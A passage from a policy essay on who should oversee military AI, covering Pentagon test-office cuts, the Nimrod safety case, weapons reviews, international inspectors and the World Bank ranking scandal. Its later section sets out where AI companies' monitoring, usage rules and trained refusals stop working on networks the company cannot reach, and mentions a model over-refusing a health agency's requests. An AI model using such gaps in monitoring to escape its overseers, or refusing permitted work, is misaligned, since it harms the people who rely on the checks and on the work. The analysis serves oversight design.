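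This argument has some merit, because the services do have their own testers and a second layer of review takes time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the reorganisation a year later and found that it had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The order had also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that keeps the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff told the auditors that they had no access to the data for about two months, while they were trying to take over their departed colleagues' programmes.

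GAO counted authorised civilian posts, whether filled or not. There were 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The lawmakers' letter gives a figure of 126 before the cut, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) says Hegseth cut nearly 100, so they may be counting something broader. The partial recovery suggests that the Pentagon came to think 30 was too few. The recovery was uneven, with the cyber team back to 9 of its original 10 posts and the land warfare team at 5 of its original 19.

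The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so staff cuts do not explain all of it. Programmes that never reach the list may be a larger gap. The "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and quick fielding, falls outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. According to the lawmakers' letter, the auditors were concerned that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. New AI systems seem likely to take a fast route, because their makers will want to field them before the models are out of date.

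Critics in Congress say all this endangers troops. In their letter, the lawmakers call the cuts a "purge" and complain that the Pentagon has never produced the analysis behind them. Congress had ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act. It had not arrived by May, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website.

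Nobody has yet identified a weapon that failed in combat because of the cuts, but GAO describes a greater risk of "undocumented shortfalls", which are hard to find. The missing report and the vanished web pages are more troubling than the staff reduction, because losing them saved little money and made the effect of the cuts harder to judge.

This may be capture, or it could be simple impatience with bureaucracy. Carpenter and Moss's test requires evidence that the interested party acted, so the lawmakers were right to ask Hegseth whether the services or defence companies had helped to choose which programmes left the list. Congress had meanwhile required the Pentagon, in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 act, to request enough money for the office to do its job. The next budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves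 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### An AI office that checks its own products

Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team, drawn from several parts of the department, to assess the AI models it uses. The team was due by June 2026. It has until June 2027 to write a common framework covering performance, testing and security, and the department should then assess its major AI systems by the start of 2028. A common framework would be clearly better than having each programme set its own tests.

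Stanley's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the team and also runs Maven, so a role map would show it as both builder and assessor. The team needs the office's engineers, but putting the test office in charge would have made the act stronger.

The AI office has also moved down the hierarchy. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, an arrangement the department had made to give it more power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. In 2025 the Pentagon moved it into the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts feared this would sideline it, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had made it faster and "more focused on execution". Greater speed does little to ease concerns about oversight. The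 same under secretary is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, so he now supervises the department's main AI builder and also judges AI weapons.

The office's record of checking itself is poor. Its Responsible AI Division is meant to ensure that the department follows its own principles on safe and lawful AI. In an audit published on 14 October 2026, GAO found that the division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts as of February. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The working council that coordinates responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that the division had been too busy to organise meetings, partly because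 it was writing guidance on generative AI.

That excuse is believable. Writing guidance is useful, and it is what one would expect from a team of three in an office with millions of users to serve. The trouble also predates the present administration. The DoD Inspector General found that two documents defining the AI office's role were still drafts in June 2024. Neglect explains most of this record without capture. But an office that measures itself by how fast it fields AI will tend to wait until last to fill the posts meant to slow that fielding down.

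### What survives in the fiscal 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a fuller set of rules in June 2026, in its draft of the next defence act. The draft would write the directive's review into law, so that no secretary could drop it by memorandum. Autonomous weapons would have to record how they selected targets and have a way for operators to stop them. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses. No AI could decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Democrats wrote most of the text and the Republican majority accepted it, which suggests fairly broad support. The draft also makes the shrunken test office responsible for ensuring that these systems work in realistic conditions.

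Both chambers released versions of the bill on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) shows that they had not settled all their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes measures for the test office. Section 212 covers the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and section 217 covers a repository for test data. These provisions match specific complaints by GAO and the lawmakers.

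The status of the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons is less certain. They do not appear among the headings of the House bill's title on research and testing. That does not prove that Congress dropped them, because an earlier draft from the House Armed Services Committee put its own section on autonomy policy in a later title. Until the final act is law, the directive is the firmest basis for the review that a designer can count on.

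### The Nimrod crash

Britain has already had a version of this problem with a military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a surveillance plane designed in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a very hot air duct in a part of the plane where the crew could not fight a fire.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The Nimrod's was meant to prevent this kind of accident, and was completed about a year before the crash. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared it for the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser, so on paper the arrangement included an outside check.

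In 2007 the defence secretary asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out what had gone wrong. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the making of the safety case "a story of incompetence, complacency, and cynicism". BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified" but gave the ministry the impression that the work was finished. The project team's leader had delegated the task to someone too junior, and QinetiQ approved the result without checking it properly. Nearly everyone assumed that an aircraft which had flown for 30 years must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a form-filling exercise.

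Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had made airworthiness a lower priority for the ministry. He named ten people across the ministry and the two companies. None of them wanted an unsafe aircraft, and most of what he described is closer to incompetence than to capture. But all three organisations had an incentive to get the work signed off. BAE wanted to close the contract, the project team wanted a completed document, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, worked for the project team. Adding an adviser did little good because the project team wanted to hear that everything was fine.

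The main remedy was a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, which opened in April 2010 outside the commands that fly aircraft and the teams that buy them. It writes the safety rules, and it approves and audits the organisations that design and maintain aircraft. Since 2015 it has been part of a wider Defence Safety Authority. Both remain inside the Ministry of Defence, so the regulator is separate from the programmes it oversees but not from the minister. Nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because military flying has changed too much since 2006 for a simple comparison.

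Britain has not copied this model for AI. The ministry's rules on dependable AI, issued in November 2024, give responsibility to a senior officer within each part of defence. This leaves the judgement close to the people who want the system, roughly as it was for the Nimrod.

### Weapons reviews in Britain, Sweden and the United States

A weapons review determines whether an armed force may lawfully use a system against other people, whereas safety regulators check whether it works without killing its users. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's 174 parties to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Only about 20 states are publicly known to have a standing procedure for these reviews, though others may carry them out quietly.

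Of the three countries, Sweden keeps its reviewers most separate from the buyer. It set up its system in 1974, three years before the protocol existed. The government appoints a delegation that includes lawyers, doctors and experts in weapons technology. The armed forces and the procurement agency must bring new projects to it. If the delegation objects, it can press for a different design or for limits on use, and the agency can appeal to the government.

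In Britain, lawyers from the three armed services carry out the reviews at a doctrine centre in Shrivenham, away from the procurement teams. They look at a weapon at several points during its purchase, while changing the design is still affordable. The United States never ratified the protocol but has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Each American service has its own lawyers review its weapons.

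None of the three countries routinely publishes its reviews. Britain has published a description of its procedure and a few American reviews have become public, but an outsider cannot tell how often reviewers in any of the three reject a weapon. States have some good reasons for secrecy, since a review may describe what a weapon can do and where it fails. But a count of weapons reviewed and rejected would reveal very little, and the protocol does not require states to publish even that.

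AI creates two problems for the procedure. First, a review takes place before fielding, but a supplier may update a model every few weeks, so a state needs a rule for how large a change requires another review. Second, the review covers the weapon in its normal use, not each strike. A Tomahawk missile would pass easily, but if the accounts of the Minab inquiry are right, the fault there lay in a database and in targeting software, which many states would not treat as weapons.

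### Clearance, authority and mandate

One argument for national oversight is that much of the evidence about a targeting system is secret, and state assessors can hold security clearances. The argument is sound, but a clearance is only useful to assessors who also have the time, facilities and data to do the work. After the 2025 cuts, the Pentagon's testers had trouble getting into the secure rooms where they could work on classified programmes.

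States also have legal authority that foreign bodies and private companies lack. A ministry can order an officer to hand over logs, and a legislature can forbid a weapon. In the United States, though, an office rarely has both the power to compel and the independence to use it. The officials who can block an autonomous weapon work for the secretary who wants it. GAO is independent of the secretary but can only make recommendations. Congress has both power and independence, but it moves slowly. The Pentagon cut the test office in an afternoon, and a year and a half later Congress was still legislating about the office's deputies and website.

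The argument from democracy is harder to assess because both sides can use it. Voters elected the president whose defence secretary made the cuts, but they also elected the Congress that created the test office and told the Pentagon to fund it. An elected government may reasonably decide to accept more risk in return for faster weapons, but its claim to do so is weaker while the reports that would let voters judge the risk are offline. The democratic argument therefore supports oversight that answers to a legislature and publishes what it can much more than it supports a ministry that assesses itself in private.

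Nimrod is the best evidence that a state can correct itself, and it helped that the dead were British. Their families could attend an inquest, where in 2008 the coroner called for the whole fleet to be grounded. The government refused, but the families could hire lawyers and lobby their own members of parliament, and the minister had by then appointed an outsider who was free to name individuals. The parents in Minab have little prospect of using any of these routes in the United States, and a purely national framework is likely to work least well for foreigners like them.

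## When an international body runs the oversight

A body that answers to many governments has less reason than a defence ministry to protect any one of them. The UN mission on Minab published its findings while the Pentagon was still holding back its own, but had to work without American evidence. International overseers usually face this problem because they get their money, staff and access from the governments they check, and a member that dislikes a finding can withhold any of the three.

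### What such a body could do

International bodies already oversee nuclear and chemical weapons, and their work suggests four jobs for an overseer of military AI.

An international body could collect declarations from states. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to list its stocks and factories, and a treaty on military AI could require a list of the weapons that select targets without an operator. Someone then has to check the list. Syria declared 26 sites after it joined the convention in 2013. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, has since heard of more than 100 others that may have been part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria* (2026), an article on a website about Middle Eastern politics. OPCW investigators began visiting these sites in March 2025,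 after the Assad government fell, and have visited more than 20.

The international body could also send inspectors to examine the software on a sample of weapons and watch operators use it. After a suspicious strike, it could hold an inquiry, collecting wreckage, logs and witness statements. It could also appoint scientists to review the research on a general question, such as how often target recognition fails in snow. States agree to scientific reviews most readily because they require no access to secret sites.

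These methods can work well on physical stocks. The OPCW (2023) verified the destruction of more than 99 per cent of the chemical weapons that states have declared.

### Why software is harder to inspect

A nuclear warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large plant. Inspectors can weigh the material, seal its container and check the seal a year later. Chemical weapons fill storage tanks and leave traces in soil and blood.

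A trained AI model is a file, and even a very large one fits on a few ordinary storage drives. The model inside a small drone takes up far less space. A state could therefore delete a banned model in front of the inspectors and keep a hidden copy.

An army could also change the model after the inspectors left. Inspectors can partly check for this with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash still matches a year later, the weapon is carrying the approved version that day, but the match doesn't show what it carried in the months between. A new hash doesn't prove cheating either, because an honest army will update its software often as its enemy changes its camouflage and jamming.

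A country can also easily hide that a weapon is autonomous. A drone that waits for an operator's order can look exactly like one that doesn't, and an update may be enough to turn one into the other. Inspectors would have to study the software to tell them apart, and they would also learn how to fool the weapon. Few armies would allow that if an inspector might report to a rival.

Some evidence is still physical. The largest models need data centres that are visible to satellites, though counting data centres would miss the small models used in drones. A strike leaves wreckage, a crater and witnesses. Designers could also build weapons to keep logs that reveal any tampering, but the state would still decide whether to hand them over. Incident inquiries therefore look more promising for military AI than routine inspections, at least until states agree on a way to examine each other's software.

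### Removing the head: José Bustani

On 22 April 2002, the OPCW's members removed its first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions (Brugger 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*). The United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget, had campaigned against him for nearly three months. An OPCW official said that Washington had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed.

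The United States blamed Bustani's management. The OPCW was on course to carry out only 55 per cent of that year's planned inspections, and an American official said that Bustani's attempt to remove his own deputy was "the straw that broke the camel's back". Bustani replied that the United States had imposed too small a budget.

He later gave another explanation. He said Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into Iraq and complicated the case for invading it. Several officials involved confirmed his account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*. John Bolton, the American official who confronted him, insists that the reason was incompetence, and confirmed offering him "a gracious and dignified exit" if he left voluntarily.

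Both explanations could be partly true, but the timing favours Bustani's, because his management is unlikely to have become intolerable so soon after being praised. Members had re-elected him unanimously in May 2000 with strong American support, and Secretary of State Colin Powell praised his leadership in a letter the following year, as the Sun Journal reported.

The convention made his removal easier because it contained no rules for dismissing a director-general. Members used their ordinary voting rule, which required two-thirds of those voting for or against. Abstentions did not count, so votes from 48 of the 98 participating delegations were enough. If the rule had required two-thirds of all 98, the motion would have needed 66 votes and failed.

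Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. Its judgment of 16 July 2003 set aside his dismissal (discussed in Stanič, 2004). The judges reasoned that international officials cannot be independent if members may dismiss them at will, and they awarded him his salary for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros. Another commentary, *Casenote*, notes that on one reading the ruling took the law in a new direction, because a tribunal had overruled the assembly of all the member states. Bustani did not get his job back. By then the OPCW had chosen a successor and the United States had invaded Iraq.

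### Spying through the inspectors: Iraq in the 1990s

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The commission had no intelligence service and few staff of its own. Governments lent it inspectors, a spy plane and listening equipment, and kept paying many of the people they lent.

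Iraq moved its files and equipment to hide them from UNSCOM's inspectors, so UNSCOM began listening to the radio traffic of the units that moved them. The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who could use the radio traffic to find hidden documents could also use it to find him.

In early 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons, to spy on Iraq. According to the Post, American agents had hidden antennas in the masts that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras, and had eavesdropped on Iraqi military communications for years without telling the commission. American officials replied that their help had served the inspections. It did, but it also made Iraq's complaints about spies partly true.

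The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. Both governments gave Iraq's weapons programmes as a reason for the bombing, so SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* overstates the consensus when it describes a "general agreement" by 1998 that those programmes had ended. But later searches suggest that the inspectors had largely succeeded before the spying helped to discredit them.

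The replacement body, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN employees and drew its budget from a fixed share of Iraq's oil revenue, so it didn't have to ask any government for staff or money. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only from governments to the inspectors.

Military AI would need at least this much separation. Knowing where a tank is parked is useful only until the tank moves, but an inspector who learns which paint pattern defeats a targeting model could help an enemy hide every tank.

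States also spy on the overseer. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence agents in a car park next to the OPCW's headquarters, where they were trying to break into its wireless network. An oversight body that held copies of targeting software would attract more such attempts.

### Changing the numbers: *Doing Business*

An unusually well-documented case of officials distorting an assessment comes from the World Bank, which has nothing to do with weapons. The Bank's yearly *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2021 the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out why some of the data had changed. The firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), draws on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three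 dozen current and former employees.

China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials complained repeatedly that the ranking ignored their reforms. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were then trying to persuade member governments, including China, to put more money into the Bank. On 16 October 2017 the team approved the next edition for printing with China in 85th place.

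The following day Kim's aides asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th, but Georgieva ruled it out as politically impossible. The team then considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but the same change would have lifted other countries too. So a few of the team's leaders looked for individual data points that they could defend changing and that would do the "least damage" elsewhere. They found three, including the score for a Chinese law on secured lending, which experts had interpreted differently. The three changes put China back in 78th place, where it had been the year before.

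Officials also altered the 2020 edition. The Bank's own review in December 2020 worked out what the ranks should have been.

| Country | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The change that raised Saudi Arabia one place was meant to move it past Jordan to the top of a separate list of the countries that had improved most. One place was small compared with its published climb of 30 places, which Taiwan News reported. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the subjects the report measured.

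Machen and colleagues blame the Bank's own leaders for the pressure and say their review implies no improper conduct by Chinese officials. They found no proof that Kim ordered the changes. Georgieva, who had moved to the International Monetary Fund by the time of the inquiry, told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). The Fund's board reviewed the matter and kept her in her post.

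Why the staff gave way is more useful to someone designing an oversight body than who gave the order. The employees knew the changes were wrong. Some were on short contracts and would have had to leave the United States if the Bank had not renewed them. Simeon Djankov, the manager behind the 2020 changes, had told a team meeting that he would find out if anyone complained to the ethics office. Many of the rules were also unwritten. When Djankov brought in a new scoring method weeks before publication, the staff said this broke Bank policy, but nobody could point to a written rule against it.

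An assessment of a targeting system contains many judgements like the one about the Chinese law. For instance, assessors have to decide whether a drone failed if it hesitated over a bus and then moved on. A team that wants the system to pass can decide every such question in the supplier's favour, and each decision will look reasonable on its own. To prevent this, Machen and colleagues recommend written methods, regular outside audits, and giving researchers the underlying data. They also suggest keeping draft rankings inside the team until the report is final, so that nobody has time to lobby over them. The World Bank's *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021) records that the Bank's board published the inquiry in September 2021. The Bank also dropped the rankings.

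### Disputed findings: Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were about to retake. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian sites in response to what they said was a chemical attack. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had not yet reached the town. Several powerful OPCW members therefore had a stake in the inquiry, which could show either that the three Western governments had bombed Syria on a false premise or that Syria and its ally Russia had lied when they denied a chemical attack.

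The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in a Syrian town. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* explains that the mission had no power to say who used it. Two OPCW inspectors objected to the report. One of them, Ian Henderson, had written an engineering study of two gas cylinders found in the town, and thought they were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His study leaked in May 2019.

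The other was Brendan Whelan, a chemist and the main author of the first draft. Whelan (2026) says that German toxicologists whom the team consulted in June 2018 had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, and that the final report left this out. He says it also left out that chlorinated chemicals in some samples were at levels expected in nature. He accuses managers of suppressing evidence to reach a conclusion they had already chosen, but does not claim to have proved that no attack took place. The Courage Foundation's *Leading International Voices and Chemical Weapons Experts Call for Accountability and Transparency* (2021) announced a call for transparency supported by a group of former officials and scientists.

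The OPCW replied that the two men did not know the whole case. According to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW's Director-General Shares Report Findings with States Parties*, the mission did most of its work in the seven months after its interim report of July 2018, and Whelan left that August. Al-Bab, which is strongly critical of the dissenters, adds that Whelan had agreed to the interim report in writing and that his draft did not rule out a chemical attack. It also says the final report dealt with most of the material held back from the interim one.

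A separate OPCW team, whose job was to identify those responsible, then re-examined the case. It tested the claim that rebels had staged the attack, for example by bringing in bodies from elsewhere, placing the cylinders by hand or contaminating the rooms with bleach. It drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements and almost 80,000 simulated trajectories, and consulted a toxicologist new to the case. The OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people, whom it could name. Syria refused the team access to the sites and said in 2021 that the cylinders no longer existed. Russia called the team's mandate unlawful and sent no evidence.

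The evidence for a chlorine attack is now much stronger than the evidence for a staged one. The 2023 team belonged to the same organisation and answered to the same director-general, Fernando Arias, who had called the dissenters' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong" three years earlier. But it brought in outside specialists and explained its reasoning at length, and nobody has produced a staging theory that fits the same evidence.

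The OPCW still handled the dissent badly. Its public response focused on the leak. Arias had ordered an inquiry, and the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) accused both inspectors of breaking its secrecy rules. The tribunal that had ruled for Bustani later found that the organisation had not given Whelan due process, and awarded him 20,000 of the 350,000 euros he had sought. The case concerned disciplinary procedure and did not decide how anyone in Douma died, though Whelan presents the ruling as confirmation of his main allegations. He also quotes an internal message, disclosed in the case, in which an aide passed on Arias's instruction to "not engage with this person".

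An overseer with good evidence can safely publish a dissent and answer it. If the 2019 report had included the toxicologists' opinion and explained why the team gave it little weight, there would have been much less to leak. Secrecy also lets a member quote selectively. In 2018 Russia's foreign minister read out part of a confidential OPCW laboratory report on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, and suggested that the poison was a substance called BZ. The OPCW had to explain that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to check the laboratories' work.

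### The inspectors who held out: Iraq in 2003

Inspectors went back to Iraq in November 2002 under a new Security Council resolution. Blix's team looked for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for a nuclear programme. The United States was preparing to invade, and said Iraq was trying to build a nuclear bomb.

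On 27 January 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. On 7 March he addressed the American case point by point. His experts thought that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for rockets, as Iraq said, and unlikely to be for enriching uranium. He said that documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger were "in fact not authentic". One of the letters carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade before its date.

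Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within days. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term in 2005 but found too little support, and he won the Nobel Peace Prize that autumn.

The United States paid about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget too, so money does not explain why ElBaradei kept his job and Bustani lost his. Three other differences seem to matter more.

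ElBaradei had evidence from his own agency. It had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s and knew the programme's sites and scientists, and its inspectors carried out more than 200 inspections in the months before the war. The 2023 Douma team, by contrast, had to work from material that other people had collected years earlier.

Outsiders could also check much of what he said. Anyone with a list of Niger's ministers could see the problem with the letter, so Washington could not dismiss the finding as one official's opinion. He reported in public, on dates that the Security Council's process largely determined, which left little time for the kind of quiet revisions that changed China's rank.

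The last difference was partly luck. France, Germany and Russia opposed the Iraq war, so Washington could not assemble a majority against the inspectors. In 2002 many governments had found it easier to abstain than to defend Bustani. Designers of an oversight body cannot arrange such disagreement among the great powers, but they can write a removal rule that counts abstentions as votes to keep the head in office.

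None of this prevented the war. Because ElBaradei was independent, the public record was right, and people could later see who had ignored it. An equally independent overseer of military AI could probably do the same, but it could not stop a determined member from using a weapon.

### Where military AI stands at the end of 2026

No international body can currently inspect a military AI system without its owner's consent. Governments are discussing the subject in at least four places.

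The longest-running talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed the subject for more than ten years and decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

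Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. During Friday night, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m.

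The members agreed instead that a group of experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. In Løvold's account of the last night, the final objections came from Russia, though headlines blamed both Russia and the United States, which preferred voluntary norms.

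Nobody can verify anything under this mandate. Even a binding protocol might not change that, because none of the convention's five existing protocols provides for international inspections. States would still rely on their own weapons reviews. The pro-treaty majority could write a stronger text outside the convention, as states did for landmines and cluster bombs, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and inspectors could visit only the states that joined.

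The UN's scientific panel on AI is better protected from pressure, but its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. A military panel could copy these sensible protections. The UN panel's job, however, is to summarise existing research, and it cannot demand data from companies or armies.

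Each of the first three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a text that states could endorse without legal obligation. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit endorsed its text, and that the United States and China did not. The text encourages testing, training and clear chains of command. It also encourages states to share information about their own oversight where national security allows, but they can report whatever they like, and no one has the right to check.

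In direct talks in 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, after another summit, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any of the written statements released after the talks.

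Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese view of further steps the two governments could take. The incident channel may be the most useful result so far, since a quick explanation of a drone that strayed over a border could prevent a war. The channel depends on each side telling the truth about its own systems, and neither has agreed to let the other inspect its logs.

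## When AI companies run the oversight

An AI company already has access to its own model and, having trained it, knows where it tends to fail. A ministry's testers have to find those failures themselves, and an international inspector may never learn of them. But a company that oversees military use of its product is judging its own customer, and it may be unable to see what that customer does on a classified network.

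### The company's tools

An AI company's usage rules list what customers may not do with its model, and a contract can tighten or relax them for one customer. The company can also train the model to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a nerve agent, and run monitoring software that flags or blocks suspicious requests. If a customer breaks the rules, the company can suspend the service.

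Most of these tools need a connection between the company and the customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what is left without one in the case of Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security agencies. The government did not dispute the technical facts.

| Tool | On the company's own cloud | On a network the company cannot reach |
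|---|---|---|
| Usage rules and contract limits | The company can compare them with actual use | They still bind the customer, but the company has to take its word |
| Safeguards trained into the model | They work, and the company can see them working | They still work, but the company cannot see when |
| Monitoring | The company can spot risky requests and block them | The customer may hold a record that the company cannot open |
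| Suspension | The company can cut off access | The company cannot recall a model it has delivered |

Claude Gov includes software that gives each request a risk score, but the software can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't read the requests, alter the model or switch it off. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before accepting. The company's main remaining leverage is that it can refuse to supply the next version.

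Trained refusals are the exception, because they are part of the model wherever it is deployed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A unit under fire can't wait for a fix. Refusals are also a crude way to enforce a contract, because a model that receives a list of coordinates can't tell whether an officer will check each one before anybody shoots.

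An AI company can keep some of its monitoring on a classified network if it hosts the model itself and its staff hold clearances. So whoever designs the oversight should ask not only whether the work is secret, but also whether the company has a working connection and people allowed to see what comes through it.

### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were already looser than its rules for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance.

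In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

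On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the second implies that the Pentagon needs the same product the first treats as a danger.

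Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The limit on autonomous warfare probably did not cover the Minab strike, because Maven's operators approve each strike themselves. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

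### Two laws and two rulings

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), so it had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

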